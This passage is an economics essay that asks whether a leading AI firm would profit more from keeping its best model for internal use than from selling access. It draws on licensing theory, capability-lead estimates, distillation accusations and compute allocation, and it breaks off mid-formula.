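# Whether an AI firm could profit from a capability lead through internal use alone

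## The question and the argument for keeping the best models in-house

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other firms build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on instruction. These firms mostly make money by selling access, so customers pay to use a model that stays on the firm's machines. A firm with the best model could instead reserve it for internal use, giving no outside customer access and making money by using it to speed up the firm's research, trade in financial markets or run other businesses. This raises two questions that people often confuse: whether the firm could make more money this way than by selling access, and whether it could do so without the rest of the world finding out.

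Both questions are interesting only if a firm has a capability lead, which is the time by which its best model is ahead of the best model anyone else can build or buy. If a firm has no lead, keeping its model in-house only takes it out of a market.

### How AI firms earn money now

Anthropic sells access to its models in three ways, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The largest is an API, which lets a customer's own software call the model and is billed by the token, a fragment of a word. Some businesses sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity, and individuals buy subscriptions that start at $20 a month. AI firms also sell products built around a model. Anthropic's enterprise customers and its programming tool, Claude Code, together bring in more than half of its revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. OpenAI has depended more on a single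 product, the chatbot ChatGPT, which brought in most of its revenue in late 2025, as Tangermann noted in *Sam Altman Loses His Cool When Asked About OpenAI’s Minuscule Revenue*.

The revenue is no longer minuscule. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the firm's share sale. That gives a run-rate revenue, meaning the quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, of about $67 billion. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

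All of this runs on computing capacity in data centres full of specialised chips. The industry measures capacity by the electrical power it draws, so one gigawatt of capacity run for a year is a gigawatt-year. Firms use the same chips to answer customers' questions, run researchers' experiments and train the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes firms opening huge clusters to their staff for both training and serving models. A firm can move capacity from one job to another within weeks or months, so it could have sold most of the capacity it uses itself. A firm that uses its model internally therefore bears an opportunity cost of compute, which is what the chips would have earned in their best other use.

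An AI firm always uses its newest model before anyone else does, because the model exists there first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee has said that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues, who collected these cases, concede that the public evidence is limited. The cases show a gap between finishing a model and selling it, but they are weak evidence for the argument because they don't show that any firm held a model back for its greater value inside. Testing takes up some of those months, and OpenAI used an early version of Voice Engine, a speech model it held for over a year, for safety research.

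### Where the argument comes from

In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, how the company planned to make money. Altman replied that they had no idea. OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman was serious, according to AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024). His answer doesn't settle whether the return would come from internal use, since a very capable system might well recommend selling access to itself. OpenAI launched its first product in June 2020 without waiting for such a system, as Fortune reported at the time.

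A decade earlier, in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a much fuller version of the dispute, arguing over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Their blog posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company seeking venture capital, which makes tools that help make better tools. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and keeps improving until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

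Hanson thought a backer should be very doubtful of the plan. Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968, had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood early, and in detail, what computers would make possible, but his team still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of builders and users. A firm that closes itself off gives up most of those insights.

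The part of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate most relevant to profit was about brain emulations, software copies of human brains that could do skilled work. Hanson expected that whoever first made them cheaper than human wages would start selling, even at the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be "irresistible". Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, argued that a developer who cared only about profit would instead spend some time improving the technology while it still had a monopoly. Selling would end that monopoly, let competitors in and reduce returns in markets the developer would otherwise have had to itself. Meanwhile, it could run its own emulated engineers for less than it would cost to hire people. Hanson replied that using your own product has an opportunity cost equal to what others would have paid you for it, so a firm gets no discount by supplying itself.

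Hanson is right about the accounting, but the price a buyer pays measures only what one sale brings in. Shulman claimed that the sale also lowers what the seller can earn afterwards. If so, the seller should subtract that loss from the price. The size of the loss depends on what buyers get. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell a service and keep the source code private. AI firms now do much the same, giving customers a model's outputs but not the model itself. Rivals can still use those outputs for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on what a stronger one produces. Much of the old disagreement therefore depends on how much competitors can copy this way, and how quickly.

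So far, AI firms have sold their models, which is closer to what Hanson expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later check of both sides' incidental predictions, also puts Hanson slightly ahead. Neither point settles what a firm with a much larger lead would do.

By 2025 the discussion had moved to real firms. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They see two incentives for it. The first is to gain more research labour, since AI researchers are an AI firm's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a firm could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, the income from selling licences "may quickly pale" beside what it could achieve internally. The second is to stay ahead of rivals. If reaching human-level AI first brings an advantage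 that nobody can overcome, a firm has reason to keep its best system from competitors and to tell them little about it.

Stix and colleagues don't estimate the size of either incentive. Their subject is oversight, and they discuss profit only as a motive. Their argument from rivalry also uses "winner takes all" in two senses. In support, they cite the observation that a model costs tens of millions of dollars to train but a few cents per query to run, which lets a leader capture a large market quickly. That is a reason to sell to everybody. Withholding the model makes sense only if firms are competing to build the next one, and if winning that competition is worth giving up current customers.

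In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel held a prize competition that asked how AI firms would ever start making money. Patel suggested that a firm that stops training bigger models stops earning after about three months, and that distillation makes it easy for open competitors to catch up if progress at the frontier slows. Marcus Abramovitch replied on 11 May 2026 with *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*. Abramovitch argues that firms can hardly cut costs without falling behind, and can hardly raise prices when customers can switch to a slightly worse and much cheaper model. The remaining option is to keep the best models in-house and start businesses with them, for instance in pharmaceuticals or in trading, an industry that Abramovitch says earns about $200 billion in net revenue a year.

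At least one leading firm can apparently cover its costs by selling, which weakens the argument by elimination. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, which appears to support Abramovitch, but Mowshowitz traces that loss to an accounting revaluation of notes as the share price rose.

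Abramovitch's essay also makes a second argument, which does not depend on AI firms being in trouble. Suppose one firm has a profitable trading edge and a second firm acquires it. Competition between them shrinks the total profit, and they split what is left. Economists call this shrinkage rent dissipation. A capability's exclusive value is the part of its earnings that exists only because nobody else has it. A firm that sells access gives up some of that value and also leaves a share of the remaining earnings with its customers. If the exclusive value were large enough, a firm could be making good money from sales and still be better off keeping its model to itself.

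### The four premises

Taken together, these sources supply an argument with four premises.

1. The capability lead lasts long enough for the firm to turn it into money.
2. Over that time, exclusive use of the model earns more than selling access to it would.
3. The firm can fund that use and staff it.
4. It can do so without anyone forcing it to sell the model or disclose it.

All four have to hold for the same firm at the same time, which is harder than finding a plausible case for each. For example, Abramovitch thinks open competitors reach the frontier in 6 to 12 months, and uses this to explain why sales will not pay. But a lead too short to make sales profitable may also be too short to build a business on, particularly a drug company. Keeping the model in-house would help somewhat, because rivals could not distil from its outputs, but it would not stop their own research.

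Almost any firm could find an internal use for a few chips that earns more than selling their capacity. But giving up sales altogether makes sense only if even the least profitable internal use of the capacity it would have sold earns more than selling it, or if exclusivity is worth enough to make up for the shortfall. Otherwise, it makes more sense to do some of each.

A firm has to fund and staff more than its chips. To use its model outside its own research, it also needs complementary assets, which are the other things an industry requires, such as licences, laboratories, data, capital and customers. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, James Miller, another guest contributor, argued that a firm can raise as much money as it wants if investors expect it to be profitable. Shulman replied that this works only if lenders trust that they will be repaid, and if the firm can approach them without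 prompting a government to seize the technology. The last condition ties funding to disclosure, because a firm that has given up its sales revenue probably needs more outside money, and its funders will want to know what they are paying for.

### Never selling, selling late, and doing both

Much of what people cite as evidence for internal use concerns something less extreme than a firm that earns its income from internal use alone. There are three cases to distinguish.

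A firm might never sell access to the model. Safe Superintelligence, whose founders announced "one goal and one product", has come closest to declaring such a plan. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will keep whatever it builds on the way to superintelligence in-house. The word "product" may still mean that it intends to sell something eventually.

Alternatively, a firm might use a new model alone for some months before releasing it, perhaps selling its second-best model in the meantime. OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-4, whatever its reasons were. Waiting gives the firm a period of exclusive use, but it loses sales during the months when the new model would have earned the most.

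A firm could also both use the model in-house and sell access to it, as the leading firms do now. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that its models help build better models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also sells access to its models. A firm that does both has to divide its chips between customers and research, but it doesn't give up any market.

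A firm relies on internal use alone only if it never sells access to its model. It may still have many customers for what the model helps it make. Shulman imagined a project that sold music, books and computer games made by its emulations. Similarly, a firm could design drugs with a private model and sell the drugs.

A firm can keep a model off the market without keeping it secret. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms, but Stix and colleagues know about it from an academic publication. Shulman's project, by contrast, sells goods to the public through a website without disclosing who or what made them. The difference matters most for the premise about being forced to sell or disclose. A firm that has to sell access no longer profits from internal use alone, but one that only has to disclose what it has may continue to do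 so, with more imitators and more attention from governments. These reduce its profits only to the extent that they cut into its lead or its freedom to act.

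## When an owner earns more by using an advantage than by selling it

The choice between keeping a model and selling it resembles one that economists have long studied for inventions such as a cheaper chemical process or a medical scanner. The inventor can use the invention, license it to other producers, or do both. The most profitable option depends largely on how much competition a sale would create and on who already has the factories, licences and customers needed to make money from the invention.

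### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats an invention as information, which is hard to sell without legal protection. Any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost, so a single sale can end the owner's monopoly. Buyers also struggle to decide what to pay, because they can't judge the information until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow concluded that the original owner could keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it.

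This is nearly the whole argument for internal use, but Arrow qualified it. The owner "may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others", in which case the monopoly may be worth little. Using information also reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to their next job.

AI firms can avoid much of this problem by selling API access. Customers get answers and not the model, so they can try the product before paying much for it and still be unable to resell it. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of Teece's *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986), describes a similar arrangement in petrochemicals. A company that licenses a process to others can keep the recipe for its catalyst secret. The licensee then depends on the licensor for the catalyst and may lose its supply if it breaks the contract. Arrow's problem is therefore a weaker reason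 to keep a model than to keep a formula, though it returns when customers use a model's answers to train their own, which is called distillation.

### The rule for keeping or selling

Suppose for now that nobody can copy what the owner sells. The owner should keep the advantage if

E > S + F

where E is its profit as the only user, S is its own profit once others have the advantage too, and F is what it collects from them in fees. The gap between E and S is the owner's loss from rent dissipation, so the rule amounts to asking whether the fees cover that loss.

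Suppose a firm discovers a pigment and can make paint from it at no cost. The price of the paint is 20 minus the number of units on sale. If the firm is the only seller, it earns the most by selling 10 units at a price of 10, for a profit of 100. Now suppose it lets one equal rival use the pigment, and each firm chooses its output while taking the other's as fixed (Cournot competition). Each sells about 6.67 units at a price of about 6.67 and earns 44.4. Together they earn only 88.9, because each ignores how its extra paint lowers the other's revenue. Even if the owner charges a fee that takes the rival's entire profit, it earns 88.9 instead of 100, so it should keep the pigment to itself.

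In insurance, by contrast, the firm could earn more by selling its advantage. Say it also has a better method of assessing claims, but no insurance licence, no policyholders and no records of past claims. It could earn 10 by starting its own insurer. An established insurer could earn 100 with the method and would pay 30 for it. Even if the sale wiped out the firm's own insurance earnings, it would be 20 better off selling.

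In the paint example, competition with one rival reduces the total profit of 100 by only 11.1. If a weak bargaining position let the rival keep half its profit, the owner would lose another 22.2. But the loss from competition grows quickly with the number of buyers. Ten equal firms with the pigment would together earn only 33, so an owner that licensed it to nine others and took all their profits would still earn far less than one that kept it to itself. An AI firm that sells access to nearly anyone is closer to the ten-firm case than to a sale to one rival.

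An owner can reduce this loss when selling by charging a royalty on each unit. Arrow showed that when an inventor licenses a large cost saving to a competitive industry, such a royalty can hold the price at the monopoly level and pass the monopoly profit back to the inventor. In the paint example, a royalty of 5 per unit plus a fixed fee for the rest of the rival's profit would earn the owner 97.2, nearly as much as keeping the pigment.

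Billing by the token works like a royalty only if the customer needs the model for every unit it sells. An insurer that runs each claim through a model pays more as it handles more claims. A paint maker that uses a model once, to find a better pigment, pays the same however much paint it goes on to sell. Metered access therefore protects the seller's profit much better in continuing services than in one-off discoveries. If there is a good case for keeping a model to oneself, it is more likely to involve discoveries.

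### How rivals change the sum

The pigment example assumes that the owner has no competitors until it creates one. Arora and Fosfuri (2003) dropped that assumption in *Licensing the market for technology* to explain why large companies license technology to firms that will compete with them. Companies do this on a large scale. Texas Instruments reportedly earned over $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its total net income over that period.

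The 1999 working version of the paper gives a compact test. Let π(N) be what each firm earns when N equal firms have the technology. A firm that licenses it to one more, and collects the newcomer's whole profit as a fee, gains

2π(N + 1) − π(N).

It earns π(N + 1) from its own production and the same again in fees, and gives up the π(N) it was earning before. With the demand for paint used above, the test gives these results:

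| Firms with the technology before the sale | Each firm's profit | Seller's income after one sale, fee included | Gain from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 88.9 | −11.1 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 50 | +5.6 |
| 3 | 25 | 32 | +7 |
| 4 | 16 | 22.2 | +6.2 |

Selling a licence becomes profitable once the owner has one rival, because the rival bears part of the loss and gets none of the fee. The seller's income rises from 44.4 to 50, while the rival's falls from 44.4 to 25. The rival then has the same reason to sell. Once each has sold one licence, both earn 32, less than the 44.4 each would have earned if neither had sold.

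The result depends on a high fee. If the market starts with two firms, a firm gains from selling a licence only if it collects at least 78% of the newcomer's profit. If its rival has already sold one, 56% is enough. Arora and Fosfuri also assume that the licensee pays up front, with no royalty per unit, so their model probably overstates the damage from metered sales.

An AI firm therefore has less reason to keep a model to itself as other firms catch up. Refusing to sell protects very little if customers can buy something as good elsewhere. Firms that can produce but have no technology to license also strengthen the case for selling, because they too absorb some of the loss it causes. The leading AI firms might all earn more if they agreed to stop selling. European chemical companies made similar agreements before the Second World War, when they restricted licences through cartels. But each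 AI firm would be tempted to break the agreement, and US antitrust guidelines on licensing cover this kind of collusion.

The model also predicts more licensing where competing technologies yield similar products. If each firm has its own variety, a licensee makes the same variety as its licensor and takes business mainly from it, whereas if the products are alike, the licensee takes business from firms across the industry. Arora and Fosfuri found this pattern in chemicals, where licensing was common in petrochemicals and air separation but limited in pharmaceuticals. There is also some evidence that licensing harms licensors. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden* reports that companies that license valuable technologies tend to see slower growth in their market share and try to compensate with stronger payment terms. The link to slower growth is only an association, and companies already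 losing market share may be more willing to license.

### Who owns everything else

The claims method was worth 10 to its inventor and 100 to an insurer because the insurer had the complementary assets. Teece divides these into generic assets, which a firm can rent or buy from many suppliers, and specialised ones, which have to fit the innovation. An innovator can safely license its technology or contract for the assets it lacks if the technology is hard to copy and the assets are generic. If the technology is easy to copy and the assets are specialised, the innovator needs to own them, but may not have the time or money to get them. In the extreme case, the assets' owners take all the profit.

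EMI, a British music and electronics company, invented the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. It started selling scanners in the United States in 1973. Hospitals weren't used to such sophisticated machines, and they needed training and servicing that EMI wasn't equipped to provide. General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976. EMI had lost its market lead by 1978 and soon left the business. Teece thinks EMI should probably have partnered with a company like Siemens. EMI had about three years before General Electric took its first orders, which is a long time by the standards of AI.

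A general-purpose model raises this problem in thousands of industries at once. The same model can check insurance claims, draft contracts, design molecules and write games, and no single firm has the licences, data and customers to do more than a few of these things. In most industries, an AI firm is like a research laboratory with no production of its own. Arora and Fosfuri find that such laboratories license more than producers do, because they have few profits of their own to lose. AI development is the obvious exception, because the firm already has the chips, researchers and experience.

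The rule applies to one use at a time, but someone who buys access to a general-purpose model can put it to almost any use. If the firm has to sell for every use or for none, it needs to add up the gains and losses across all of them. Suppose a model is useful in one industry like paint and several like insurance, and the firm can collect 30% of a buyer's profit in each. Selling would cost it 42.2 in paint, where its own profit of 44.4 and a fee of 13.3 would bring in 57.8 instead of 100. But selling would gain it 20 in each industry like insurance, so three of those would make selling more profitable overall. These numbers are invented, and one industry with an enormous exclusive value could outweigh hundreds of small ones. A firm may also be able to avoid the all-or-nothing choice by forbidding certain uses, or by selling a weaker model and keeping the best one.

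A reader of Abramovitch's essay made a similar objection. Companies that own shopping centres rent the units to shops instead of running the shops themselves, and railway stations do the same with coffee chains, so the reader asked why an AI firm should be different. Abramovitch agreed that specialisation has benefits and that most of these shops have thin margins or small markets. Abramovitch's claim was only that a few industries, with trading as the main example, offer very high profits to whoever has exclusive use of the best model.

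A shopping centre landlord with no coffee business loses nothing when its tenant sells coffee, and the tenant brings a brand and trained staff. An AI firm is in the same position in insurance, and probably in most industries. The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, a landlord can rent a unit to only one tenant at a time, but an AI firm can sell the same model to every competitor in an industry, and they may then compete away the profits it hoped to share. Second, an AI firm's customer can learn quite a lot about how to build a competing model, whereas renting a shop doesn't teach a tenant how to build a shopping centre.

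### Distillation as a cost of selling

Some customers use distillation to build competing models. This is slower and more expensive than copying a formula, as Arrow's buyer could, but faster than developing an equal model alone. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

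Seven months later, US security agencies made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six firms, said distillation was the core of those firms' development strategy, and judged that it had made their development significantly faster and cheaper. They said Moonshot, for example, trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also listed Claude Code among the sources MiniMax distilled, so selling a finished product instead of bare API access doesn't prevent copying.

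It is hard to say how much distillation harms the seller. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses. Sellers can defend themselves without leaving the market. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If that holds up, a firm can prevent most of the harm and keep its customers, so it has much less reason to stop selling.

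Withholding a model doesn't guarantee a long lead either. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave it to trusted defenders for security reasons, not for profit. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that anyone could already download a model with similarly strong abilities from the Chinese firm Z.AI.

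We can't tell from one case how quickly rivals would have caught up if Mythos Preview had been on sale, but they had other models to learn from. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A firm that withholds its model can't stop competitors from selling theirs, and rivals can close much of the gap by distilling the second-best model.

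### How long a lead lasts

The easiest gap to measure is the one between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first publicly sold closed model to match each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released it a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models came out roughly two to six months after the closed models they matched.

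Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites a figure of four months from the research group Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's Barry puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the gap in offensive cyber tasks was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Three to seven months is a reasonable summary. The longer figures come from cybersecurity, where AI has recently made large jumps.

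The relevant lead may be even shorter, because rival closed models count too. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

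These comparisons all start from the date when a model went on sale, but as Raschka notes, firms may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A firm that finishes a model three months before selling it has three more months of exclusive use than the public dates suggest, provided that no rival has an equally good private model. Outsiders can't easily check whether a rival has one, and the firm itself may not know, so it is risky to build a business on the assumption that none does.

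A lead this short limits what a firm can earn by keeping a model to itself. In the paint example, the owner earned 100 from exclusive use, or 88.9 by selling to one rival and taking all of that rival's profit. If these are yearly figures, and the lead lasts seven months if the firm keeps its model but only five if it sells access, because selling allows distillation, then the firm earns 58 over the lead by keeping the model and 37 by selling. But if the firm needs three months to set up its paint business and can sell access immediately, it earns only 33 by keeping the model, so selling is better. If the lead were only three months, it would end before the paint business was ready to use the model.

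A reader objected to Abramovitch that whatever the firm can do now, the whole world can do in 12 months. The best reply is that some gains outlast the lead. A firm could patent a molecule or sign customers to long contracts. Teece suggests that an innovator could buy up scarce complementary assets while they are still cheap, before announcing what it has. Using a model to build its successor could also extend the lead itself. Without a lasting gain, exclusive use is worth only a few months of profit.

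Sellers also have limited time to profit from a lead. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, and they describe a widespread fear that models will become a commodity. Prices are falling because customers can get a similar model elsewhere. This reduces both the fees in the keep-or-sell rule and the exclusive value, so falling prices don't necessarily favour keeping.

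### Kantrowitz's rule

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in Big Technology in July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz proposed that an AI firm's strategy should depend on the size of its lead. If one or two firms have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several firms are nearly tied, they should sell products built on their models. If a firm has a narrow lead, which is where Kantrowitz placed OpenAI and Anthropic, its best move may be to keep its best model and use it to build products that competitors can't match. He reasoned that competition among leading firms drives down the price of models anyway, so a firm that will end up competing on products might as well start with an advantage.

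The advice for a long lead is right for most industries but not all. A firm with a long lead can charge a high price, and it would need other companies' assets in nearly every industry it might enter. But it is also much like the sole owner of the pigment, and unlike EMI, it has time to build a business around its invention. If it can get the assets it needs, a long lead is the best reason to keep a model to itself.

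Kantrowitz and Teece largely agree that when firms have similar technology, the profits go to whichever has the best products, distribution or computing capacity. Arora and Fosfuri's model implies that these firms will probably also keep selling their AI models, because each gains from a sale even if the industry as a whole loses.

The advice for a narrow lead is the hardest to defend. Competitors can buy or download a model that is only slightly worse, so the firm's advantage is small and lasts only a few months. Building on that advantage makes sense only for products the firm can finish and sell within that time. In practice that means software, which is what Kantrowitz has in mind. AI firms already employ programmers, and Kantrowitz argues that established software companies are struggling with old products and rigid organisations. A firm that won customers this way might keep some of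 them after its lead ended.

Kantrowitz expects that withholding models from the API would "demolish" the firms' API revenue just as they prepare to sell shares to the public, and admits that the move may be unlikely. Altman rejected the idea in an interview the same week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Many of the firms' own products would not count as internal use anyway. Claude Code, one of Kantrowitz's examples, still gives its users access to the model.

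## What computing capacity earns when it is sold and when it is kept

Every answer from an AI model takes time on a chip, and a chip that is working for the firm isn't available to a customer. Keeping the model for internal use therefore costs the firm whatever those chips would have earned from serving customers. This cost didn't apply to the owner of the pigment, who could make paint and license the pigment to others without running short of it.

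### Why electricity is the wrong measure

Electricity is a small part of what it costs an AI firm to use its own model, though it may seem to be the only cost once the firm has its chips. Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, running at 71% of capacity and paying 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity comes to about $590 million a year, including an extra 14% for cooling and other overheads. That is about 7% of the full cost of owning the data centre, which is about $8.5 billion a year. Most of the rest comes from the $38 billion that, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the owner has to spend up front.

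The relevant cost of a particular use of compute is its opportunity cost rather than its full cost, because the firm pays for chips it has bought or leased whether they serve customers, run experiments or sit idle. If customers are waiting, the opportunity cost of an internal project is what they would have paid. It is close to zero when the chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, and the project then only has to earn enough to cover the power.

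Customers were waiting for computing capacity for most of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough capacity to meet demand, despite record spending. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Thompson's explanation for holding back Mythos

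The analyst Doug O'Laughlin argued that AI ended the era in which internet companies could serve one more user for almost nothing. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (April 2026), the analyst Ben Thompson replied that nobody with AI chips leaves them idle to save on power, so the decision that matters is what to run on them. Microsoft's cloud business, for instance, had just disappointed investors because the company gave scarce chips to its own products.

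Thompson then applied this to Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. He took the security risk seriously but thought Anthropic also had commercial reasons. It was already short of capacity for its existing models, and users were complaining that Claude had got worse. A general release would have worsened the shortage, especially if it included subscribers who pay the same fee however much they use. Holding the model back also made it harder to distil. Thompson argued that making distillation harder could lower Anthropic's costs, because good open models make chips more useful to everyone else, who then bid up the price.

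The shortage of computing capacity is a weaker reason to withhold a model than it looks, because a firm can also ration by price. Subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and usage fees brought in the rest, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Anthropic could have left Mythos out of its subscriptions and charged a high usage fee for it. It later did something similar with Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for the smaller Opus 5.5.

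But the relevant measure is revenue per chip, not revenue per token. If a Fable token takes two and a half times as much computing as an Opus token, the two models earn the same per chip at those prices. If it takes more than that, every Fable sale displaces Opus sales that would have brought in more revenue. So a firm short of capacity may well be right to hold back a very large model that customers won't pay enough for, but it would then use the chips to sell the smaller model. Thompson's argument explains why a firm might be selective about which models it sells, but not why it would stop selling them altogether.

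### How to divide the capacity

A firm should move capacity from customers to internal use for as long as the next unit would earn more inside than outside, and stop when the two are equal. Suppose it has K gigawatts and uses x of them internally. If V(x) is what it earns from internal use and S(K − x) is what it earns from sales, the best division satisfies

V′(x) = S′(K − x)

where V′ and S′ are what one more unit of capacity adds to each.

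Take a firm with four gigawatts and the following invented returns, in billions of dollars a year:

| Gigawatt | Added if used internally | Added if sold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 60 |
| Second | 50 | 45 |
| Third | 30 | 35 |
| Fourth | 15 | 25 |

The firm earns the most, 235, by keeping two gigawatts and selling two. Keeping all four would earn 175 and selling all four would earn 165, so a firm that compared only those two options would choose internal use and earn 60 less than it could.

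A firm normally earns the most by selling some of its computing capacity and keeping the rest, because returns on each use fall as more capacity goes to it. Inside the firm, the most promising experiments run first, and a trading strategy can absorb only so much money before its own trades use up the profit. Sales also bring in less per unit as they expand, because the customers who value the model most will pay more than the next ones.

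Keeping all capacity for internal use is best only if V′(K) ≥ S′(0), meaning that the least useful internal gigawatt earns at least as much as the most valuable gigawatt sold. In the table, the fourth internal gigawatt would have to earn 60 instead of 15. For a firm too small to affect the market price, even the last chip must earn more internally than that price.

In the example, keeping all four gigawatts would be the better choice only if exclusive value added more than $60 billion a year.

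Firms can't always move capacity this freely. Although Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different makes of chip across its cloud suppliers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell its models through their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to switch that capacity to research.

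### How the leading firms divide theirs

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, a split of about 60 to 40.

Only a small part of research computing trains the models that firms release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that only about a tenth of it went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final training runs took about 23% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.AI, whose budgets were far smaller. This makes the allocation rule more realistic, because a firm can run somewhat fewer experiments when customers will pay more for the chips,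 but it can't usefully do half of a final training run.

Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes companies paying to use its Gemini models. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with internal systems such as recommendations. At Meta, recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, used about half the capacity in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Epoch AI, which collected these figures, thinks Meta has probably shifted towards frontier AI since then.

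Meta earns advertising revenue from its recommendation systems without selling anyone access to them, which shows that internal use can make money on a very large scale. But Meta already had the users and the advertisers, and these specialised systems are valuable mainly to a company that has both.

Researchers at AI firms are also using more of their firms' own models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had been doubling roughly every month. The API price fairly measures what this use costs OpenAI if customers would have bought the same capacity, but it overstates the cost of work run on chips that nobody else wanted at the time.

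### What customers pay for a gigawatt-year

In a May 2026 comment on Abramovitch's essay, a reader estimated that a gigawatt-year of computing capacity costs an AI firm $12 to 15 billion. The reader also thought that Anthropic was using about one gigawatt to serve all its customers, who were then paying at a rate of $44 billion a year.

Nobody had measured that gigawatt. The reader started from an outside estimate that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was over 70%. This implied that serving cost about $12 billion a year, or roughly one gigawatt's worth. In general,

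revenue per gigawatt-year sold = c / (1 − m)

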